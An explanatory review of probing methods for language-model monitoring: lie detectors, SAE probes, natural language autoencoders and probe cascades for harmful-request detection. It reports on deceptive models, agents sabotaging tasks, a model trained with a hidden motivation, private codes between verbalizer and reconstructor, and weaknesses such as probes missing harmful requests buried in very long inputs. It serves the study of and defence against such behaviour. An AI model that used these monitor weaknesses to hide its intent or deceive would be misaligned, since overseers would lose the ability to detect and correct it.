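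The table shows the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones on Llama 3.3 70B. The middle column gives the results for a probe trained on simple true and false statements, including negated ones, in a chat format.

| Test | Apollo's instruction pairs | True and false statements | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, different prompts | 0.862 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Characters, same prompt | 0.438 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
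| Likelihood | 0.399 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Persona belief | 0.747 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.170 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

Apollo's probe fell below chance once both answers had the same prompt, scoring 0.170 on the compliance test. The researchers supplied both answers, so a probe that detected only an intent to deceive should have scored about 0.5. The low score suggests that the probe tends to score obedient answers as honest, even when they are false.

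The new probe is also linear. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on the same kinds of statements as the probe in the middle column, plus questions for which the system prompt required the wrong answer. The true answer to these questions violated the system prompt and was improbable, so the probe couldn't rely on obedience or likelihood instead of truth. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. It also scored at least 0.900 with characters on all three models in the study, which is better evidence because its training data contained no characters.

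The conflict tests probably don't rule out every property that a probe could track instead of truth. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 when the characters' true and false answers appeared in the same prompt.

The correct result for a probe also depends on how the concept is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when the model is playing a role. This definition may suit someone who wants to catch false information, but someone looking for a model that deceives its users may not want to flag statements made in a role.

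A probe that ranks examples well may still not provide a usable threshold. Al Zami and colleagues report that an instruction-pair probe at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.12 on the denials of knowledge in Liars' Bench. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the lies well, but it caught none of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers.

Larger and more varied training sets may help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes for falsehood, some of them non-linear, trained on up to 152,980 examples. In tests where AI agents sabotaged their tasks, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than a separate language model did, at a false positive rate of 1%.

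## Detecting a concept with a probe or an SAE

There are two ways to detect a concept with an SAE's latents.

The simpler way to detect a concept with an SAE is to find a latent whose description matches the concept and use its value as the score. Choosing a latent this way needs no labelled texts, but the descriptions can be wrong. For each of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found the latent that best separated the two classes and had GPT-4o describe it. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but GPT-4o described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the descriptions for Italy would have missed it. Another latent, which responded to strings of numbers, picked out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUROC of 0.782. Even a single latent therefore needs to be tested on labelled texts.

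The other way is to fit an SAE probe, which takes several latents as its inputs. For each latent i, Kantamneni's team computed the gap between its average values on the two classes:

gᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over positive texts − mean of fᵢ over negative texts|

They kept the k latents with the largest gaps and fitted a logistic regression on those k values. They used an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set unhelpful weights to exactly zero.

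Researchers expected SAE probes to help most when labelled data are scarce or noisy. With 20 labelled texts and 3,584 entries per activation, many directions separate the classes, most of them by chance. If the SAE has already learned a few latents that capture the concept from unlabelled text, the probe only has to find them. A probe with 16 inputs is also less able to memorise wrong labels. However, these benefits depend on the SAE having learned suitable latents. When 16 latents are chosen from 131,072 using only 20 texts, some may also be chosen because they differ between the classes by chance.

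### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B with the public Llama Scope SAEs. Their 113 tasks included deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball and whether one sentence followed logically from another. All the probes in the main comparison read only the last token.

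They used five methods on the raw activations:

- logistic regression
- logistic regression on the activations' main principal components
- k-nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents. The total number of latents in the SAE made little difference, but SAEs with more active latents per token did better.

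To measure what SAE probes add, the team used a test they call the "quiver of arrows". It imitates someone who tries every available method on a dataset, keeps the one with the best validation AUROC and uses it on the test set. They ran it with and without SAE probes and compared the test scores. Adding a method can lower the test score, because it may get the best validation AUROC by luck.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in four ways:

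| Condition | What they changed | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |
| Covariate shift | Test texts altered, on 8 datasets | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

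Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation texts no longer resembled the test texts and were a poor guide for choosing a method, so the methods needed a direct comparison. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any level of scarcity, imbalance or label noise, and they often did worse than logistic regression under covariate shift.

One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. For one of the shifts, the researchers translated the test sentences into French, and the latent's AUROC fell to 0.64 because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. They also tried removing latents whose descriptions looked irrelevant to the task. This raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two datasets, much less than the shift had lowered it, so irrelevant latents were only a small part of the problem.

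### Reading more than the last token

Earlier work at Anthropic found that SAE probes did slightly better. That work differed by using each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a text. This makes more sense for latents than for raw activations, because a high latent value should mean that the latent's concept appeared somewhere in the text.

When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. However, the SAE probes now drew on every token, while the baselines still read only the last one. To make the comparison fairer, the team added an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read:

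score = Σₜ aₜ(v·hₜ), where aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The vector v is the direction for the concept, and q determines each token's weight aₜ. The weights add up to 1. When attention probes were added to the baselines, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. Most of their apparent advantage had come from using more of the text, which probes without an SAE can also do.

### Harmful intent

Google DeepMind found a similar result on a safety task. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

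By design, a prompt's wording was an unreliable guide to its label. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get round a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained harmful-looking text but only asked the model to do something like count its words. The 4,046 training examples used four jailbreaks and two kinds of harmless request. The 3,850 examples for testing distribution shift came from other datasets and used new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

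A linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. The best single latents couldn't fit the training data well. SAE probes with about 20 latents fit it and did well on validation texts from the same sources, but they were distinctly worse on the shifted data. The researchers had expected the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

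In another experiment, Smith and colleagues fitted linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.002 on test data from the original sources, but by 0.048 on the shifted data. The SAE was therefore discarding information that helped the probes, mainly on the shifted data.

The linear probe scored 0.999, so this task could not have shown a large advantage for SAEs. The linear probe had also benefited from an SAE. While preparing the data, the team noticed that an SAE latent for question marks separated the classes well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison.

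They could not determine why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly. The SAE may also represent misleading properties of the text as cleanly as relevant ones, in which case limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from relying on the misleading ones.

The team gave basic research on SAEs lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool. It said this result alone would not have been enough to justify the change, but other groups had also reported negative results. One example is AXBENCH, in which single SAE latents were worse than linear probes at detecting concepts.

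### Personal data at Rakuten

The strongest evidence for SAE probes comes from the personal-data detector that Goodfire built for Rakuten. To avoid training on users' real personal data, Goodfire used synthetic messages. The real messages varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, using English and Japanese text. Probes then classified each token. A name or address counted as found under the strict measure only if the probe marked exactly the right tokens, and under a looser measure if it marked at least half of them.

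In the real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal data than any other kind of probe. They beat ordinary probes on raw activations by a wide margin and attention probes by a smaller one. The fine-tuned DeBERTa model did as well as the SAE probes on exact matches and better on the looser measure. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire also compared its best SAE probe with language models that received written instructions to find personal data. It used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall:

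F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe scored 96%, while the same Llama model scored 51% when given instructions instead. Larger language models performed about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much. These savings come from probing a small model, so a probe without an SAE would also provide them.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones:

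- The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies.
- Its SAE had only 8 times as many latents as the activation has entries, where earlier work mostly used 32 times as many. A larger dictionary may split a concept into narrow latents that generalise less well.
- It classified tokens instead of whole texts.
- Much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English data alone, from the same distribution as the training data, the SAE probes had no advantage.

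The choice of classifier may also have mattered. Goodfire tried several and kept the best for each kind of input, which was a random forest for the SAE latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both combine many decision trees, so neither probe in the main comparison was linear. A decision tree splits the data on one input value at a time. This suits SAE latents, which should each have their own meaning, better than raw activations, where a concept's direction usually involves thousands of entries. Goodfire also used random forests for nearly all the probes in its tests with wrong labels, where SAE probes generally did better even in English.

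### Moderation at OpenAI

Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, also found an advantage for SAE probes. They used a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model than those in the other studies. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens of general text, then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversations.

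They tested four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews. Their SAE probe took each latent's maximum over all tokens and used the 1,000 latents that differed most between the classes. They compared it with a linear probe on the last token and with a method they call prompted probing. Prompted probing adds a question after the text, such as whether the passage contains violence, and fits a linear probe on the last token of the extended prompt. The question makes the model encode the relevant information at that token.

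Both the SAE probe and the prompted probe generally beat the ordinary last-token probe. The prompted probe worked best with few examples, but the SAE probe roughly matched it when there was more data. Combining the two helped little further. On film reviews, however, the SAE probe did worse than the last-token probes when data were scarce, probably because the last token already summarised the sentiment and the other tokens mostly added noise.

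Tillman and Mossing also trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and did the same with conversations and single messages. Among probes that did equally well on data like their training data, SAE probes generalised worse than ordinary last-token probes in two of four cases. Prompted probes did at least as well as ordinary probes in all four, but they require the model to process the text again with the question attached, which removes much of a probe's advantage in compute.

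The comparison didn't include an attention probe. Since attention probes removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins in the 113-dataset study, they might have done the same here.

The four studies differ as follows:

| Study | What the detector classifies | Rivals that use raw activations | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Whole texts | Five methods on the last token, then attention probes | No average gain |
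| Smith and colleagues | Whole prompts | Linear probes | Worse under distribution shift |
| Goodfire | Single tokens | Tree-based classifiers and attention probes | Best of the probes on real data |
| Tillman and Mossing | Whole passages | Last-token linear probes, with and without a question | Usually better, mixed under distribution shift |

A probe on raw activations, with well-chosen pooling, is the better starting point for classifying whole texts. An SAE probe is worth trying in a case like Rakuten's, with token-level labels, synthetic training data and several languages, especially if a suitable SAE already exists.

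### Do better SAEs close the gap?

Most of the SAEs in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so their weaknesses could be temporary. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types did slightly better as inputs for probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

It is hard to tell which concepts an SAE has missed in a real model, because there is no list of the model's true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from known concepts. Each of its 16,384 concepts has its own direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is the sum of the directions of about 34 active concepts. Some concepts tend to occur together, and some can be active only if a broader one is, just as "dog" implies "animal".

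They then trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and matched each latent to the concept with the closest direction. The latents of the best SAEs detected their matching concepts with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes for the 4,096 most common concepts averaged 0.974.

Every concept in this test had a direction by construction, so non-linear representations can't explain the SAEs' errors. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute these errors partly to the training objective. An SAE with fewer latents than concepts can reconstruct activations better by mixing concepts that often occur together into one latent, but that latent then detects each concept less well. The type of SAE with the best reconstructions was poor at detection.

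The artificial data also suit linear probes perfectly, and nobody knows how closely the data resemble a real model's activations. The test evaluates single latents, so it provides little evidence about probes that combine several latents.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found a flaw in how SAEs compute their latents. The encoder uses a dot product, which grows with both the activation's length and its alignment with the latent's direction. A poorly aligned activation with length 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.1 therefore scores 10, while a well-aligned one with length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 scores only 8. Most current models rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, so an activation's length hardly affects what the layer computes.

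They therefore replaced the dot product with

s = eᵝ‖h‖ᵃ cos(h, e) + c

where e is the latent's detecting direction and c is a constant. Training chooses β, which sets the overall scale, and a, which sets how much length matters. With a = 1, the score is proportional to the dot product apart from the constant, and with a = 0 it depends only on the angle. (Here h is the activation after subtracting a learned centre.) When all latents shared one value of a, training settled on about 0.26. In the example above, and leaving out the scale and constant, the scores would then be 0.33 and 1.46, so the better-aligned activation wins.

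On Qwen3-8B, the best single latent's accuracy, averaged over eight classification tasks, rose from 0.667 to 0.808, and to 0.813 when each latent had its own value of a. Reconstruction quality stayed the same. Most of the improvement came from latents with no counterpart in the standard SAE. Many of the standard SAE's latents responded mainly to long activations.

The gain was smaller when a classifier could use five latents, and on Gemma 2 2B it was only 3.4 percentage points. The standard SAE did better for sentiment. Naihin and Stambler compare their SAEs with standard ones, so the result doesn't show how close a single latent now comes to a probe on raw activations.

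Delisle and Tan identified another problem in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026). In many models, a few extremely large values cause most of the variation in the activations to lie along one direction. An SAE can then have excellent overall reconstruction while reconstructing the other directions badly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

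An SAE's random starting point also affects which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In the five most affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in an SAE trained from a different starting point, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

One solution is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also improved reconstruction of the remaining variance, but it had little effect on detection: with 20 latents, average accuracy over four text classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

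Better SAEs have made single latents more accurate, but none of these improvements has been shown to make an SAE probe outperform a good probe on raw activations.

### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

An SAE can also reveal concepts that nobody has thought to label. Smith and colleagues discovered the question marks in their data using an SAE, and doubted that they would have noticed them with linear probes alone.

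In another example, Kantamneni and colleagues used the dataset with unreliable labels for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and found a latent that responded to ungrammatical text. On the mislabelled sentences, this latent was more accurate than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which was more accurate than logistic regression. This is probably because the two probes had learned some of the errors in their training labels, while the SAE had learned the latent without any labels.

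However, probes can reveal some of the same problems, as logistic regression did with the mislabelled sentences. Researchers ran a probe for AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of general text to see what it had learned. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks, which pointed to the same flaw in the dataset that an SAE latent had revealed. An SAE has the advantage that it can list several differences between the classes separately, while a probe combines them into one score.

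Because the aim is to find flaws in the texts, the SAE doesn't have to be for the model that will run the detector. One can examine the texts with a public SAE for Gemma 2 and then fit the probe on another model. An SAE can also help people find a new concept to detect, such as a type of personal data that the original labels missed. Once they have labelled some examples of it, they can fit an ordinary probe.

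Discoveries about the model itself are harder to trust, because latents vary between training runs and an SAE may have no latent for the concept that matters. Work on SAEs continues, though, and Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) include SAEs for activations averaged over a whole conversation turn.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead of as a sum of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two further copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

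loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. This resembles the training of an SAE, but with text in place of the latents.

Gradients can't pass through the choice of words, so the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions, and training makes those that lead to better reconstructions more likely. Both copies first train on Claude's summaries of the text before each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer produces nonsense. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

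Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language might be Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

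Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more controlled test. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation that caused dozens of odd behaviours, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. AI agents then tried to find the motivation without access to the training data. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

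An NLA's description can also contain false claims. In one example from Anthropic, a description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. People can catch such errors by checking the text, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. A description can be false even when the reconstruction is accurate. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found, using artificial data with known answers, that verbalizers and reconstructors consistently developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false statements.

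Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether a natural language autoencoder's (NLA's) descriptions of a model's activations reveal information that the model doesn't report when asked. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, or the native language of an essay's author. With nearly every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so this advantage may be limited to weaker models.

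Every test score improved during the first 100 training steps, but some later fell even as the reconstructions continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding a short final phase in which another language model rewarded true statements and penalised false ones.

The main obstacle to using NLAs as detectors is the compute they need, because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation. For a model with 9 billion parameters, a 300-token description takes about 5.4 × 10¹² FLOPs, 300 times as much as computing the activation. Describing every token in four 200-token messages takes more compute than building the probe in the earlier worked example. NLAs are therefore better suited to examining a few suspicious conversations than to checking every message.

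An NLA may remain usable after small changes to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to lightly fine-tuned versions of four models without retraining the NLAs. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

### Individual neurons

Finding concepts may not require training a dictionary or a verbalizer. The feedforward block in each layer computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called neurons, before it adds its result to the residual stream. Many researchers turned to SAEs because they thought most neurons mixed unrelated concepts.

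The evidence is mixed on how well individual neurons separate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found that single neurons often represent several concepts (cited in Tillman and Mossing). But in GPT-2 small, an early language model, Chaudhary and Geiger found that neurons separated geographic facts better than SAE latents did (cited in Kantamneni and colleagues).

People can browse neurons in much the same way as SAE latents. In November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the internals of language models, added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

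Using individual neurons as detectors requires no extra training, and unlike SAE features, neurons don't vary with the SAE's random initialization. But even if a neuron responds to only one concept, that concept may also involve many other neurons. A detector of personal data might need to combine hundreds of neurons, and choosing and weighting them would again require labelled texts.

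## Detecting a concept with a probe or a fine-tuned classifier

Ordinary probes and SAE probes both read a model's activations. Their main rivals are language models that read the text itself and output a label. These come in three common forms:

- a separate model, usually smaller than the one it checks, fine-tuned on labelled texts
- an existing model with written instructions, such as to answer whether a message contains personal data
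- a copy of the deployed model in which only the last layer has new weights

Retraining only the last layer saves compute because the classifier and the deployed model share all the earlier layers. A message runs through those layers once, and their output goes to both the original last layer, which helps generate the reply, and the retrained copy, which produces the label.

A probe saves even more, because it only adds one or two dot products to activations that the deployed model has computed anyway. For a company whose agent runs on Llama 3.3 70B, the extra compute for each token is roughly:

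| Detector | Extra FLOPs per token |
|---|---|
| Probe with two learned vectors | 16,000 |
| Retrained copy of the last layer | 1.7 × 10⁹ |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Llama 3.3 70B with instructions | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |

The figure for the last layer is one eightieth of the figure for the whole model, which has 80 layers. The others come from McKenzie and colleagues, who say their probe uses about a million times less compute than a medium-sized classifier, based on the ratio of 1.6 × 10¹⁰ to 16,000. They count only the probe's multiplications, so counting its additions too would halve the ratio.

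Prompting the deployed model to check its own input takes the most compute of these methods, because instructions placed before the message change all the activations after them, so the model has to process the message again. Placing the question after the message would let the model reuse the activations it has already computed for the message.

### Bioweapon prompts at Anthropic

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared these options for detecting prompts that ask for help with biological weapons. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts that people had written to try to get past earlier safeguards. Many of the harmless test prompts looked harmful,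 which made false alarms more likely than in ordinary use.

All the models were from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest stood in for the deployed model, and four smaller ones served as separate classifiers. To score them, the researchers plotted the share of harmful prompts caught against the false positive rate, on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, and measured the area under the curve. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. An ordinary AUROC would depend mostly on false positive rates too high for practical use.

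| Classifier | Compute, as a share of the largest model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Below the 0.6% model |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% models |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Slightly above the 25% model |

The compute estimates for the probes and the retrained layer are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential. The probe applied after an added question works like Tillman and Mossing's prompted probes, and here the question is about harmful biological information.

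A probe can therefore match a separate classifier that is 2% of the deployed model's size, but only with suitable pooling. With plain averaging, the same kind of probe was worse than a classifier a third as large as the first.

Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers instead of only the last one gave no clear improvement. On data like their training data, the partly retrained models had much higher errors than fully trained models with the same test performance. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the large model's representations help a classifier generalise to unfamiliar prompts, which would also benefit probes.

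The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the separate classifiers. Developers can train small models on far more data than these classifiers received, or train them to imitate a larger classifier. Either could improve performance without increasing the compute needed to run them.

### High-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes for high-stakes conversations with six language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four of these, the largest with 12 billion parameters, on the same synthetic conversations as the probes. They also prompted all six, using the best of four sets of instructions for each. To avoid refusals, they compared the probabilities that a prompted model gave to two fixed answers, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes, rather than letting it write freely.

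The average AUROC over six test sets was:

| Deployed model | Probe on its activations | Same model with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.877 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.916 | 0.929 |

On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe did about as well as prompted or fine-tuned models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The gap between the probe and the best classifier was wider at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough to block messages automatically.

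The probes' performance also varied widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. On a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, the probes beat every language model except Llama 3.3 70B. On posts about mental health, they did worse than nearly all the language models, and McKenzie and colleagues couldn't explain why. Some of the probe's errors came from single words. For example, it flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not the same question without the word "emergency".

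The probes outperformed the prompted Llama 3.3 70B after examples from the test sets' sources were added to their training data. The fine-tuned classifiers didn't get these examples, so we can't tell whether they would have improved as much.

Fine-tuning was also harder to get right. Results varied a lot between training runs, and the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B did worse on unfamiliar data than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, possibly because of poor settings. The project used about $7,000 of compute, and debugging was most expensive for the fine-tuned models. Someone with little fine-tuning experience may therefore get a usable probe well before a usable classifier.

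### Where the plain linear probe fails

Both studies used prompts of moderate length. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from January 2026, tested inputs of up to a million tokens. The task was to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is difficult because harmless questions about computer security can look very similar.

The researchers trained their main probes on about 3,200 prompts, none of them very long, and tested the probes on nine datasets that all differed from the training data. To build the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or between large blocks of code. The long harmless prompts combined ordinary coding questions with similar code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

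They combined the nine error rates into a weighted average. A false alarm on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. This average is useful for ranking classifiers, but it isn't the share of prompts a classifier gets wrong.

A linear probe with mean pooling had a weighted error of 6.18%, compared with 2.64% for the non-linear probe the researchers selected and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions. The probes were more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than Flash.

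The plain linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in very long inputs. It also missed 63% of those that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 26% for the selected probe.

Poor training may explain some of the gap between the linear and non-linear probes. The researchers had tuned their training procedure for probes with many more parameters. Linear probes trained this way on public datasets had a median AUROC of about 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for ordinary logistic regression. A well-fitted linear probe might have done better on the short prompts, but mean pooling would still have diluted the signal from a short request in a very long input.

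Whether the selected probe or Flash ranks higher also depends on how errors are weighted. When the researchers reduced the weight of a missed attack from 5 to 1 and reset the probes' thresholds to match, the selected probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. Flash had no threshold to adjust because it answered only yes or no.

### Pooling for very long inputs

Suppose a harmful request fills 50 tokens of a 900,000-token input. Mean pooling gives the request only 1/18,000 of the weight in the score. Better pooling rules have to detect such a passage without reacting to every odd token in the rest of the input.

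**Moving average.** With sₜ for the score of token t, this rule computes

mₜ = α·sₜ + (1 − α)·mₜ₋₁

starting from m₀ = 0, and takes the highest mₜ as the score of the text. Both the Anthropic study and the DeepMind one used α = 0.5, so the current token counts for half, the one before for a quarter, and so on. If ordinary tokens score 0, a single token with a score of 8 raises the average to only 4, while five in a row raise it to 7.75.

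However, this average covers only a few tokens in practice, and a text of 900,000 tokens offers many chances for a short run of high scores. Researchers also fit the probe on averages over whole texts but apply it to single tokens, whose scores vary much more.

**Attention.** An attention probe averages the token scores with learned weights. DeepMind's version first passes each activation through a small neural network, then adds up the scores of several "heads", each with its own weights. I'll write yₜ for the network's output on token t.

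The weights in each head add up to 1, so a long text can still dilute a short passage. If each of the 50 harmful tokens gets e⁵ ≈ 148 times as much weight as an ordinary one, together they receive 89% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but 0.8% in a 900,000-token prompt.

**MultiMax.** This rule replaces each head's weighted average with a maximum:

score = Σₖ maxₜ (vₖ·yₜ)

where vₖ is the learned vector of head k. Adding harmless text can't lower this score, so it doesn't hide the request. But like any maximum, the score tends to rise with length, and the researchers set the thresholds on short texts.

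**Rolling windows.** The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens, then takes the highest:

rₜ = Σⱼ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ)

score = maxₜ rₜ

Both sums run over the ten tokens that end at t, and q determines each token's weight. These formulas describe one of the probe's ten heads. A 50-token request fills several windows completely, however long the rest of the input is. A single odd token usually shares its window with nine ordinary ones, which reduces false alarms.

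The results match these explanations:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Attention in rolling windows | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
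| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

A MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82% of the long harmless inputs. Small language models can also do poorly on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper version of Flash, missed 55% of the long attacks.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and, on its own, found some similar to MultiMax. The best design's weighted error, 2.53%, was not significantly different from the selected probe's.

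As the table shows, an ordinary attention probe also works on long inputs if its training data include them. But including them made training 22 times as expensive. The main difficulty is memory. For a model like Gemma 2 9B, the activations for a single million-token text take up 14 gigabytes at one layer, about five times as much as those for all 1,000 short texts in the earlier worked example. The researchers had to build a system to move activations in and out of the chips' memory during training.

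None of this matters much for short texts. On public datasets where text length didn't change between training and testing, the plain attention probe was among the best, with a median AUROC about 0.03 higher than logistic regression's.

### Rare concepts and cascades

Suppose one message in 1,000 contains a harmful request, and a probe catches 95% of these with a 1% false positive rate. Among 100,000 messages, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct. A large language model with the same error rates would have the same share of wrong flags and take far more compute to run.

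A cascade combines the two. It has a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂ for the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the message passes
- if s ≥ τ₂, the system flags it
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, the larger model decides

Suppose 1 harmful message and 95% of the harmless ones score below τ₁, while 40 harmful messages and 10 harmless ones score above τ₂. The larger model then has to read the remaining 59 harmful and 4,985 harmless messages, about 5% of the traffic. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the results are:

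| System | Harmful messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct | Messages the larger model reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 999 | 9% | 0 |
| Larger model alone | 95 | 999 | 9% | 100,000 |
| Cascade | 96 | 60 | 62% | 5,044 |

The cascade beats the larger model alone because the probe has already cleared most of the harmless messages that the larger model would have flagged. This depends on the two making different errors, but the harmless messages that the probe wrongly flags are often hard for the larger model to classify too. If the larger model wrongly flagged 10% of these messages instead of 1%, the cascade would raise about 509 false alarms, and only 16% of its flags would be correct.

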